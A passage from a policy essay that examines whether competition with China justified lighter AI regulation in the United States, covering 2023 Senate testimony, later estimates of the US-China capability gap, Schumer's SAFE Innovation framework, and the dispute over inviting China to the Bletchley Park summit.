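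This is an argument against one particular kind of rule, based on competition with China. It also suited LeCun's employer, Meta, which had just released Llama 2, a model whose weights (trained parameters) other companies could download.

Several senators doubted that openness would favour the United States. Mark Warner, the chairman, said that publishing the weights of capable models helped foreign governments as much as it helped start-ups. Talk of democratising access also reminded him of social media, where Congress had never set guardrails. Ding partly agreed with Warner. He supported openness for basic architecture but preferred that companies offer powerful models through an interface they controlled. OpenAI did this with ChatGPT and could therefore block Chinese developers.

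Senator James Lankford pointed out that Alibaba offered Llama 2 on its cloud service. LeCun said it did so only outside China. Ding then argued that open networks of innovation would always favour the United States in the long run, even if some secrets leaked. When Lankford asked what he based this on, Ding cited satellites, where Washington had relaxed its export controls after finding that China could buy the parts in Europe. Lankford replied that satellites were a finished technology, whereas a research partner in AI would receive inventions almost as soon as Americans made them. Senator Michael Bennet drew the opposite lesson from space, saying that a failure to protect American technology had let China become a near-peer competitor there without paying the full cost of developing it.

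Marco Rubio, the vice-chairman, pointed out that a government doesn't need the best AI to rely on AI when deciding whether to go to war, and that an authoritarian government might feed its system flattering data. He also wondered whether the United States could safely limit itself if it faced an "AI general" without limits, though he conceded that limits might still be right. If second-rate AI is dangerous enough, a two-year lead offers less protection than Toner, Xiao and Ding implied, and a longer lead would not remove the danger.

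### The reply from Hannas and Chang

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who also worked at CSET, had previously managed collection of open Chinese scientific material for the Central Intelligence Agency. On 6 December 2023 they submitted comments titled *Risk, alignment, and guarding against doomsday scenarios* (Hannas and Chang, 2023) to one of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, a series of meetings with outside experts. Hannas and Chang called it reasonable to argue that the United States was far enough ahead to slow down temporarily for safety, but they asked how long that would remain true and gave four reasons for doubt.

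The first was that China was following fast, for which they quoted Ding and Xiao's "not far behind" sentence without giving its basis. They also date the study to July 2023 in their text, which makes it look like a correction of the June essay, although their footnote gives the right month, April. The quotation shows that Ding and Xiao had been more impressed by Chinese models in the spring than in the summer, not that those models were close to GPT-4.

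They also argued that China could win without being at the cutting edge. Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent Chinese investor, had said that Americans were obsessed with the best algorithms when useful applications mattered more. Lee had recently launched a language model called Yi, which used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA. Yi is equally good evidence of fast following and of the dependence that Toner, Xiao and Ding described. The argument about applications conflicts with Ding's claim that China was bad at spreading technology. Statistics supported Ding's claim, but none measured the use of language models.

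The third reason was China's long record of acquiring foreign technology by legal and illegal means. Like Jason Matheny's warning about stolen models, this is a better argument for tighter security than for faster development. The last reason was that language models might not lead to artificial general intelligence (AI that equals or exceeds human abilities across most tasks), and China was funding other approaches, including methods that learn from small amounts of data. Nobody could rule this out, but Hannas and Chang did not say how advanced the work was.

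Their more lasting contribution was to describe what they called the "calibration problem". A government that wants to move no faster than necessary has to know how fast its rival is moving, and the US government did not know this about China. Hannas and Chang estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts able to follow Chinese science in the original language. China had about 100,000 people monitoring foreign science, through a system dating from 1956. They asked for a national centre to track Chinese progress through open sources.

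They believed that the United States could keep its lead only with policies for safe and responsible innovation, so they were not asking Congress to leave AI alone. Their complaint about missing data also applies to their own side, since someone who can't measure the gap has no better grounds for calling it small than for calling it large. Calibration makes sense only if some speed is both safe and fast enough to keep America ahead.

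### How much delay can a lead absorb?

As an illustration, suppose the West is *G* months ahead and pauses for *T* months. The rival continues, but depends on the West's work for a fraction *f* of its progress, so it advances only *T*(1 − *f*) months during the pause. The remaining lead is *G* − *T*(1 − *f*). This is the same subtraction as for premise 3, with the rival's delay, *c*, equal to *fT*.

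A *G* of 30 is the midpoint of "two or three years", and a *G* of 7 is Epoch AI's average for the period since 2023. The values of *f* are invented. A negative result means that the rival has taken the lead.

| Length of pause | *f* | Months of lead left if *G* = 30 | Months of lead left if *G* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 24 | 1 |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 27 | 4 |
| 12 months | 0 | 18 | −5 |
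| 12 months | 0.5 | 24 | 1 |
| 24 months | 0.5 | 18 | −5 |

With a lead of 30 months, the West stays well ahead in every row, and the value of *f* hardly matters. With a lead of seven months, a one-year pause loses the lead if the rival is independent and barely preserves it if the rival is half dependent. So Toner, Xiao and Ding could be vague about dependence only because they thought the gap was so large.

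The formula probably overstates the leader's advantage in a short pause. A rival seven months behind still has seven months of the leader's finished work to learn from when the pause begins, so it can continue at full speed until it reaches the point where the leader stopped. Its dependence on American work would slow it immediately only if it had been using each new result as soon as it appeared. For a six-month pause, *f* could therefore be close to zero even if Chinese laboratories invent very little themselves.

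A milder rule that slowed American progress by 10 per cent would delay it by only 1.2 months a year. Even with *f* at zero, a seven-month lead would last nearly six years. The essay's defence of guardrails therefore holds even with a much smaller gap than the essay assumed, provided the guardrails are light, but a defence of a long pause does not.

### The gap after 2023

When China's Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, China's best models were far behind and seemed likely to fall further back. Instead they gained ground, as Sheehan (2026) recounts in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 wiped hundreds of billions of dollars off American technology shares. Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that DeepSeek's R1 model had put Chinese AI squarely at the global frontier. Some analysts had been following DeepSeek, but according to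 Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, people in the wider American debate had not expected its success. Alibaba was developing its Qwen models, which developers around the world now use, long before that success.

Three organisations have since tried to measure the gap. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. Stanford's annual AI Index compares the top US and Chinese models, and Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports the latest comparison.

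| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Stanford's AI Index, in Caixin Global | Top American and Chinese models, 2026 | 2.7% in performance |

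The two estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro differ because of the choice of tests. The model scored 96 per cent on one mathematics competition, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, it scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and two of them used unpublished questions that developers could not easily have trained on. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than DeepSeek's, even though CAISI belongs to the department that restricts chip sales to China. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores, so the difference is not a sign of false reporting.

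CAISI combined the results using a method from school examinations, treating models as students and tasks as questions. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task, and a model's chance of success depends on the difference between the two. On the resulting scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so the American model's odds were about 12 times better. That difference is hard to see in a gap of 2.7 per cent, because percentage gaps shrink when both models approach full marks, however far apart they are on harder tasks.

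Even a gap measured in months depends on how it is defined. New models appear at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an earlier American model's score exactly. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three solutions: count from the American model that scored just below the Chinese one, count from the one that scored just above it, or fit a line through each country's results and compare the lines. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 in December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 144.0 in March and OpenAI's o3 146.8 in April, so the first two methods both give a gap of roughly eight months. They can differ much more when releases are further apart.

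### The 2023 estimates in hindsight

Toner, Xiao and Ding were right that China would not take the lead. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Their estimate of the gap was wrong, at least as a guide to how long the lead would last, because the gap never exceeded 14 months in that period. Their sources may still have described the situation in 2023 accurately. If the best Chinese models of June 2023 were about as good as GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020, they were three years behind. But a follower can cover in one year what took the leader three. The race argument depends on how soon a rival will catch up, and the age of the rival's current technology is a poor guide to that. Toner, Xiao and Ding did acknowledge that Chinese AI might still improve markedly.

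They also overestimated how much a shortage of chips would hold China back. Epoch AI puts the training compute of DeepSeek-V3 at about a sixth of GPT-4's, yet the March 2025 version of V3 scores well above GPT-4 on Epoch's index. Two years of better methods had made up for the missing hardware. Sheehan credits China's recovery to its researchers and to the engineering resources of companies such as Alibaba. But he says American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have far more capital and computing power, and he cites the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

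Censorship set Chinese AI companies back, but only temporarily. Sheehan reports that some waited months for approval and that others gave up generative AI for industrial uses. He thinks regulation failed to stop China from catching up, not that it helped. This is awkward for both sides of the 2023 debate. The essay predicted that heavy rules would hold Chinese developers back, while its opponents predicted that much lighter rules would hold back American ones.

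Hannas and Chang were more accurate about fast following, although the quotation they relied on did not prove it. They were also right that Washington was watching too little, since DeepSeek surprised so many people. Their suggestion that China might overtake the United States by another route has not come true so far. China caught up by using large language models, as American companies did.

LeCun's prediction has proved partly right. Open models have become shared infrastructure, but many of the leading ones are now Chinese. Even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, has begun to release some of their weights. Epoch AI found in 2026 that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. American start-ups can build on Qwen as freely as Lee built on LLaMA, so openness has benefited more than one country.

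Ding's argument about diffusion is harder to judge. CAISI found in an earlier evaluation that DeepSeek was contributing to a rapid rise in worldwide use of Chinese models, but foreign downloads don't measure adoption by Chinese factories and offices, which was Ding's subject. He has since restated the argument in *China's AI Implementation Gap*, citing regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled workers. If he is right, China could match American models and still gain less from AI than the United States does.

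### Distillation

In September 2026 the US government accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, so it doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

The technique is common, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. People disagree about how much of China's progress it explains. The size of the gap can't resolve this, because a country would stay some months behind whether it mainly copied or did its own research with fewer chips.

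If distillation explains most of China's progress, *f* in the calculation is high and the comparison of China to a cyclist in a slipstream is right. A long American pause would then eventually slow China too, and going faster would do little to lengthen the American lead. Controlling access would do more, but it is harder than Ding suggested to the Senate in 2023, when he recommended offering powerful models through an interface so that companies could decide who used them. Distillation works through that kind of interface, and a company can stop it only by recognising which customers are collecting answers to train a rival.

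## China as a reason to regulate

For most of 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, used competition with China to argue for AI rules. He agreed that losing to China would be dangerous, but thought the two countries were competing over rules as well as technology. He warned that if Congress didn't write rules for AI, the Chinese government would write them for everyone.

### The April announcement

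On 13 April 2023, Axios' *Scoop* (2023) made public Schumer's plan to legislate on AI, two days after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) published its draft rules for generative AI. In Senate Democrats' *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, Schumer's office called the Chinese draft "a wake-up call to the nation" and said the United States must not let China "lead on innovation or write the rules of the road".

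Under the plan, companies would have to let independent experts test AI systems before public release and show users the results. Schumer added four guardrails. The first three, "Who", "Where" and "How", would inform users and give the government the data it needed to regulate. The fourth, "Protect", would align AI systems with American values.

Schumer had been circulating this framework for months, so the Chinese draft, which the CAC published the same week as his announcement, can't have prompted it. The announcement did not describe the draft's contents, and none of the guardrails dealt with Chinese exports or international standards. This supports Sheehan's complaint that American politicians used China's rules as a political prop.

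A few days later, Schumer suggested that the 2022 law supporting American chip factories could be a model for AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Schumer Says Congress May Give Support — and Guardrails — for AI* (2023). He was now using China to argue for public spending as well as regulation.

### The June speech

Schumer set out the full framework on 21 June at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (transcript in CSIS, 2023). He called it SAFE Innovation, for security, accountability, foundations and explainability. He referred explicitly to China only under "foundations", which meant protecting democracy. He said that if the United States did not set norms for AI, the Chinese Communist Party "could leap ahead of us and set the rules of the game". He wanted guardrails that fitted democracy and that other countries would adopt. The framework's one-page summary, which The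 Blaze quoted, said the country should not let the party "craft the standards" for AI.

In the prepared text, *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, Schumer also disputed premise 1. He argued that if people thought AI was unsafe, their distrust would slow or stop innovation, so guardrails would help the industry. He gave no evidence for this, though Jeffrey Ding made a similar point to the Senate that September.

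Yet Schumer cited foreign rivals as a reason to limit regulation on explainability. He wanted companies to tell users in simple terms why a system had given a particular answer, but he opposed making companies reveal their algorithms, partly because adversaries could exploit that information. This is a sensible limit on a disclosure rule, and it resembles the objections to regulation that he was trying to overcome.

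### The closed forums

Schumer thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so he and three other senators held nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" between 13 September and 6 December. Miller (2023) reconstructed them in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* from public statements and interviews with participants. More than 65 senators attended the first, along with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk. Schumer asked whether the government needed a role in regulating AI, and every guest raised a hand. Senator Elizabeth Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent".

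At the first forum, Schumer said only government could require safeguards of everyone, because some companies would never adopt them voluntarily. But in *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he mentioned China's "huge resources" and the risk of falling behind, not its rules. At the second forum, on 24 October, he called for at least $32 billion a year in non-defence funding, the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. The Hill's *Schumer* reported that week that he thought America was ahead of China "but the gap is narrowing".

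The last two forums took place on the same day. The eighth, to which Hannas and Chang submitted their comments, was about catastrophic risks, and the ninth was about national security. Most of the ninth forum's 21 guests, including Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, came from technology and defence companies or had worked in defence. By Miller's count, Schumer mentioned China or Chinese investors eight times in an opening statement of about 450 words. In *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (2023), he listed three points of agreement, none of them about rules: American leadership in AI was an advantage, keeping it required more money for defence AI, and China was the only country able to compete.

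At the ninth forum, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice warned that defence and intelligence agencies were escaping the safeguards that applied to the rest of government. Senator Todd Young came closest to the idea of writing rules for the world. FedScoop's *With AI development, Schumer says U.S. needs to hold competitive edge* reports that he wanted diplomats and Western AI companies to harmonise regulations across countries. By December, Schumer was using China mainly to argue for spending, although he still promised a comprehensive bill.

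### How one country's rules could spread

Schumer never explained how China would write rules for other countries. There are at least three ways it could happen.

Exports are the first way Chinese rules could spread abroad. A company that builds a product to satisfy its home regulator may sell the same product in other countries to avoid the cost of a second version. Sheehan expected Chinese rules to become default settings this way, affecting content controls on language models in Indonesia and the safety features of self-driving cars in Europe. But the Interim Measures of July 2023 exempted generative AI developed for use in other countries, as Fortune (2023) reported. A Chinese company could therefore sell an uncensored chatbot in Indonesia without breaking them. Whether it would do so depends on how much a separate version costs and whether Indonesian customers object to the censored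 one.

The second is technical standards. Committees of engineers and officials at bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on how a technology should work or how to test it. The standards are usually voluntary, but governments and large buyers often require them, which favours companies whose products already comply. Standards are a real channel of influence but a weak argument for a domestic AI law, since American engineers can take part in these committees whether or not Congress passes one.

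China could also influence AI rules abroad if governments with no AI law of their own copied its algorithm registry or security assessments. Sheehan thought such tools could serve democratic oversight as well as censorship, so a government could copy China's methods without adopting their purpose. Governments looking for a model in 2023 could also choose the European Union's draft AI Act. If the United States did nothing, the EU was at least as likely as China to influence them. Schumer's warning that China could set the rules if the United States did not is much weaker if an ally might set them instead.

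Foreign companies obey EU rules because they want European customers, and some then apply the same rules everywhere. The CAC lacked this influence over OpenAI, which did not offer ChatGPT in China.

Sheehan ranked leadership in AI governance well below Beijing's other motives, partly because of what China regulated first. Its first rules covered recommendation algorithms, a minor subject in international debates on AI governance, and its second covered "deep synthesis", a term hardly anyone used outside China. A government seeking to lead the world in AI governance would probably have regulated something else first. His finding weakens the claim that China planned to set the world's rules, but rules made for domestic reasons can still spread, as his own examples of exports show.

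### The argument from values

Other senators worried more about the values built into AI systems than about who wrote the rules. At the 16 May 2023 hearing where Altman proposed licensing, Senator Chris Coons raised Beijing's insistence that AI developed in China reinforce Communist Party values. He asked how AI could instead promote open societies, democracy and open markets, according to CCIA (2023), a technology trade association.

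In a question quoted in Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion*, Coons also asked about one way of doing this, "constitutional AI", a training method that gives a model written principles to guide its decisions. The method makes the argument more concrete because developers can choose the principles, though a party censor could also use it to instil the party's own.

MeriTalk summarised Schumer's framework as requiring AI systems to "align with democratic values at their core". China's rules also require companies to build official values into their models, though the values are very different. In the United States, a law that dictated what a chatbot could say about politics would face a First Amendment challenge. Schumer said he did not want to impose "one viewpoint", but he never explained how a regulator would test for democratic values without doing so.

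The journalist Geoffrey Cain made a harsher case before another Senate subcommittee on 13 June. In *America, the Vanguard of Democracy, Must Stand Up to China’s AI Totalitarianism* (Cain, 2023), he described how the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, combined cameras with face and voice recognition to monitor the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. He said they had sent 1.8 million people to camps. He also said Huawei was selling similar surveillance systems abroad as "smart cities" that would fight crime and manage traffic.

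Cain wanted the United States to lead the development of global AI standards through the United Nations and other bodies. He also proposed prison for American executives who helped develop AI with Chinese partners if the party was likely to use it for oppression. As examples of American involvement, he cited Thermo Fisher, which had sold DNA collection equipment to police in Xinjiang, and Microsoft's Beijing laboratory, which had trained people who later led surveillance companies.

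His evidence supports rules on what American companies sell and whom they work with. It has little bearing on whether OpenAI should need a licence for its next model, because the systems in Xinjiang were not chatbots and China was already exporting them. The day after the hearing, a senator cited his evidence on the Senate floor as a reason to lead on AI standards and pass a national data privacy law (Congressional Record, 2023). In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce had cited competition with China as a reason to oppose a privacy law.

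### One set of facts, two conclusions

Supporters and opponents of regulation rarely disagreed about what China was doing:

| Fact about China | As a reason to regulate | As a reason not to slow down |
|---|---|---|
| It published rules for generative AI before the United States | Schumer: America should write its own before Beijing sets the norms | Shyam Sankar: models built under Chinese rules could become the world's standard, so America should not pause |
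| It uses AI to watch and control people | Cain: America should lead on standards and punish companies that help | Marc Andreessen: the West has to win, and regulation is in the way |
| It invests heavily in AI | Schumer: lasting innovation needs guardrails that people trust | Mike Rounds: competitors would "leap ahead" during a pause |

The two sides disagreed about how a country comes to set norms. If other governments follow whoever legislates first, delay in Congress is dangerous. But if customers adopt the values and defaults of whoever makes the best products, the danger is anything that slows American companies. Schumer's warning in June that China could "leap ahead" and then set the rules fits the second theory at least as well as the first, so an opponent of regulation could have given the same warning.

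Both methods have precedents. American internet companies spread American habits of free expression around the world under few federal rules. The European Union spread its privacy rules without having companies of comparable size. The United States had a large market and the leading AI companies, so it could have tried both methods, provided its rules were light enough for the companies to keep their lead. The argument therefore still depends on premise 1.

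### No statute, and an order that lasted 15 months

Congress passed no comprehensive AI law in 2023. In May 2024 Schumer and his three colleagues, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a roadmap that left most of the work to committees. They again asked for $32 billion a year. They also suggested considering a ban on using AI for "social scoring", or rating citizens' behaviour, and contrasted such a ban with the Communist Party's use of the practice. Schumer had wanted to require testing before release in April 2023, but the group now asked committees to work out when a requirement might be justified.

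President Joe Biden had meanwhile acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected a model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests, but they did not need permission to release it. The order also directed the Commerce Department to plan how the United States would promote AI standards abroad, much as Schumer and Cain had wanted.

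President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another, which made it American policy to sustain and enhance the country's "global AI dominance". The revocation exposed a weakness in trying to lead the world by executive order, because foreign governments have little reason to align their laws with American rules that the next president can quickly cancel.

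### Guardrails and the race in 2026

Trump has since moved part of the way back. In June 2026 he signed an order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which were meant to hold back Chinese AI, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

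The delay from early access is much too short to support the race argument. Even if the government used all 30 days, that would be a small part of the American lead, which CAISI had estimated at about eight months. Withdrawing a finished model is a heavier burden, because its developer loses customers and can't predict when it will get them back.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but he also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

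Schumer had used China as an argument for guardrails, whereas Trump accepts them only if they do not leave the United States too far behind. He did not say how far would be too far, but his condition is looser than the race argument, which objects to losing the lead at all. It also makes American safety policy depend on estimates of Chinese progress. If the gap closed, a rule that was acceptable when the gap was eight months might become unacceptable, even if the danger it addressed had grown.

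## The dispute over inviting China to the Bletchley Park summit

While senators in Washington argued about how to stay ahead of China, the British government invited China to a summit on the dangers of AI, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The invitation bears on premise 5, that no verifiable agreement could bind both sides. Senator Mike Rounds and Jason Matheny had doubted that such an agreement was possible, but neither side had yet tried to reach one.

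### The invitation

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit in June 2023, and in August it was still unclear whether China would be invited. Darren Jones, a Labour MP, wrote for UKTN (2023) that China "ought to be" there, though he expected tension between China and the United States to keep military AI off the agenda.

In September, news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher earlier that year on suspicion of spying for China, which he denied. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom Beijing had sanctioned, told MPs on 11 September that there was "a potential espionage cell operating in and around Westminster". He also asked why ministers would not call China a threat, according to *Security Update* (2023) in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. The same day, he told Channel 4 News that he did not believe China should be at the AI summit.

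Eight days later the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, confirmed that Britain had invited China. HuffPost UK's *China Invited To UK AI Summit Despite Commons Spy Row* reported his argument that Britain could not protect its public from AI if it excluded one of the leading AI nations. The same day, an MP asked the government what assessment it had made of the invitation's effect on national security. Paul Scully, a technology minister, replied four weeks later in a written answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023). He repeated Cleverly's argument almost word for word and did not describe any assessment.

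China accepted the invitation, but it was unclear whether its officials would come. The United States had tightened its chip export controls on 17 October, and Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute. Less than a week before the summit, Sunak told reporters he could not be 100 per cent certain that China would attend, according to LBC's *UK will wait and see if China attends AI summit, says Sunak* (2023).

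### The case against

On 26 October, Liz Truss asked Sunak, her successor as prime minister, to withdraw the invitation. City AM's *‘No reasonable person’ can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes much of her letter. She wrote that the Chinese state had used technology "to aid its oppression of millions" and saw AI as a means of control. She reminded Sunak that in 2020 Oliver Dowden, then digital secretary, had ordered the removal of Huawei's equipment from Britain's 5G networks. She thought that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit.

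The Huawei comparison is weak because a telephone network supplier may have access to the network for years, while a delegate at a two-day conference learns only what other delegates choose to say. Espionage was still a reasonable worry, since Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for a worldwide attack on Microsoft's email software in 2021. But the government could limit what Chinese delegates heard by controlling which sessions they attended. Dowden, by then deputy prime minister and defending the invitation, said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries".

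Critics also objected that an invitation would give Beijing legitimacy by letting it present itself as a responsible power whatever it did at home. Limiting China's part in the summit could not resolve this objection. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) quotes Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, who said that China's research on computer vision served domestic surveillance, perhaps contrary to values it endorsed in international agreements. Ministers did not really rebut the objection, but argued that safety mattered more.

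Truss's prediction that China would break its word matters only if Sunak was going to ask China for a promise at the summit. He was planning a joint statement about the risks and an international panel of experts to report on the science. If Truss was right, that was a strong reason not to rely on a treaty with China, but a much weaker reason to keep it out of a discussion.

Much of the dispute was about Britain's general policy on China. Truss had been preparing to label the country a "threat" when she lost office, while Sunak preferred "epoch-defining challenge", as Forrest and Devlin (2023) note in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. Duncan Smith said that engaging with China "only makes us look weak", an objection that would apply to a summit on any subject.

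### The case for

On the day of Truss's letter, Sunak answered in a speech at the Royal Society, published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He said that any serious plan for AI had to include an attempt to work with every country leading in the technology, and that AI "does not respect borders". The dangers he listed included chemical and biological weapons and, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity losing control of AI completely.

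His argument works best for dangers of this kind. An AI model that could help terrorists build a weapon would threaten Britain wherever it was developed, and only the Chinese authorities could directly restrain a developer in Hangzhou. Britain wouldn't have to trust them if they also had reason to fear the weapon. The argument is weaker for harms such as biased hiring software, which a government can regulate where people use it.

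This argument shows that China should eventually be part of an agreement, but not that it had to attend the first meeting. Britain could have agreed a position with its allies before approaching Beijing. Bob Seely, a Conservative MP who had pushed for a tougher line on China, nonetheless called the invitation "broadly good news". He accepted that China might find out what everyone else was doing and then act on its own, but he did not want to exclude it before talks had started.

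Several G7 leaders were not going to attend the summit, and Chatham House thought that China's presence would help Britain assert itself in AI governance. That ambition helps to explain why Sunak was willing to upset his own party, though his case for inviting China does not depend on it.

Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, who had organised the pause letter, wanted China there for a different reason. In September he told Axios that the British process was now the best hope of "slowing down" AI, and that it was "absolutely critical" for China to play a leading role. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, he also said China's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow the release of AI if they wanted to, though he acknowledged that Chinese regulation had implications for surveillance.

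Aguirre was right about releases, but his letter had asked laboratories to stop training more powerful models, and the Chinese rules did not require that. Beijing had also acted alone and for its own reasons. Its approval process is therefore good evidence that a government can restrain its AI companies, but it provides little evidence about whether two rival governments could agree to do so.

### What happened at Bletchley Park

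China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendee list also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI, and the companies Alibaba and Tencent.

Wu spoke at the opening session on 1 November alongside Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, whose department ran the export controls on chips. Raimondo said that even as nations competed, "we can and must search for global solutions to global problems" (*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, 2023). Wu offered to increase dialogue on AI safety and help build an international mechanism for governing AI. He also said that all countries had "equal rights to develop and use AI", Reuters reported. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, took this as a reference to the export controls. Wu's delegation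 asked for a larger role for developing countries and promoted President Xi Jinping's new Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*.

That day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They also agreed to develop risk-based policies, but these could differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so a government could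 plausibly claim to have complied with the declaration without changing anything at home.

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme scheduled Sunak to meet a small group of governments, companies and experts on the second day, while Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, met other ministers. Sunak's group, which did not include China, issued *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), a statement on testing new models.

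| | Bletchley Declaration, 1 November | Testing statement, 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU, including China | 10 countries and the EU, without China |
| Companies | None | 10, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind; none Chinese |
| Subject | The risks of frontier AI and research into them | Testing models before and after deployment |
| Main undertaking | "To identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks | Governments plan to build up their ability to test, and to share results where it is safe |
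| Inspections or penalties | None | None |

The testing statement envisaged cooperation among governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Declaration the day before, 18 were not part of the statement, including China, India and Brazil.

China's science ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the summit's second day. Journalists had assumed that China was absent for the whole day. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) noted that Britain had not listed him and that he was missing from the group photograph. The ministry would not explain why China had not backed the testing proposal, and the British government would not discuss individual countries. Dowden had said before the meeting that for some sessions "it might not be appropriate for China to join".

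It is unclear whether China refused to join the testing arrangement or was never asked to. This matters for premise 5, because a refusal would be evidence that Beijing resists outside scrutiny of its models. If Britain never made an offer, China's absence shows only whom Britain wanted to work with.

### What the summit showed about premise 5

Sunak told reporters that some people had opposed inviting China and others had said Britain would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong," he said. He was right about those who had predicted no agreement, because China signed. But that could not show that Truss and Duncan Smith had been wrong to oppose the invitation.

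Donelan told the House of Commons on 9 November that three predictions had failed: that China would not come, that it would not sign, and that it would not agree to keep collaborating (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit*, 2023). The first two had clearly failed. China had also agreed to keep collaborating, but a week after the summit she couldn't know whether it would. None of the MPs who questioned her criticised the invitation. Greg Clark, the Conservative chair of the science and technology committee, called it a considerable achievement to get the United States, the European Union and China to agree a communiqué.

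The summit showed that diplomacy could continue despite intense rivalry. Chinese and American officials agreed on a description of AI's dangers, including loss of control, two weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls. An agreement to limit AI would first need a shared description of this kind.

The Bletchley Declaration could not show that China would keep a promise that required a sacrifice. In the earlier formula for a joint pause, *l* is what a side loses by holding back while the other races. For the declaration, *l* was close to zero because nobody had to hold back, so signing it required almost no trust. The signatures are therefore little evidence of what either China or the United States would do if compliance meant delaying an important model. The declaration tested neither Truss's prediction nor Matheny's doubts about verification, because it contained nothing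 specific to abide by.

Western governments and companies also bound themselves to little. Matt Rodda, Labour's spokesman, pointed out that all the commitments were voluntary and asked what would happen if a company stopped cooperating. Donelan said the government would eventually have to legislate but should not rush. Bletchley therefore produced no binding agreement among allies with which to compare China's behaviour.

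Experts disagreed about whether more could follow. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated despite their hostility. The precedent is encouraging, but that treaty mainly restricted countries that had no nuclear weapons. A comparable deal on AI would keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other third parties without requiring the United States or China to fall behind. Even that could be difficult, because Wu, as Henshall reports, defended the open release of AI models, which lets anyone obtain them.

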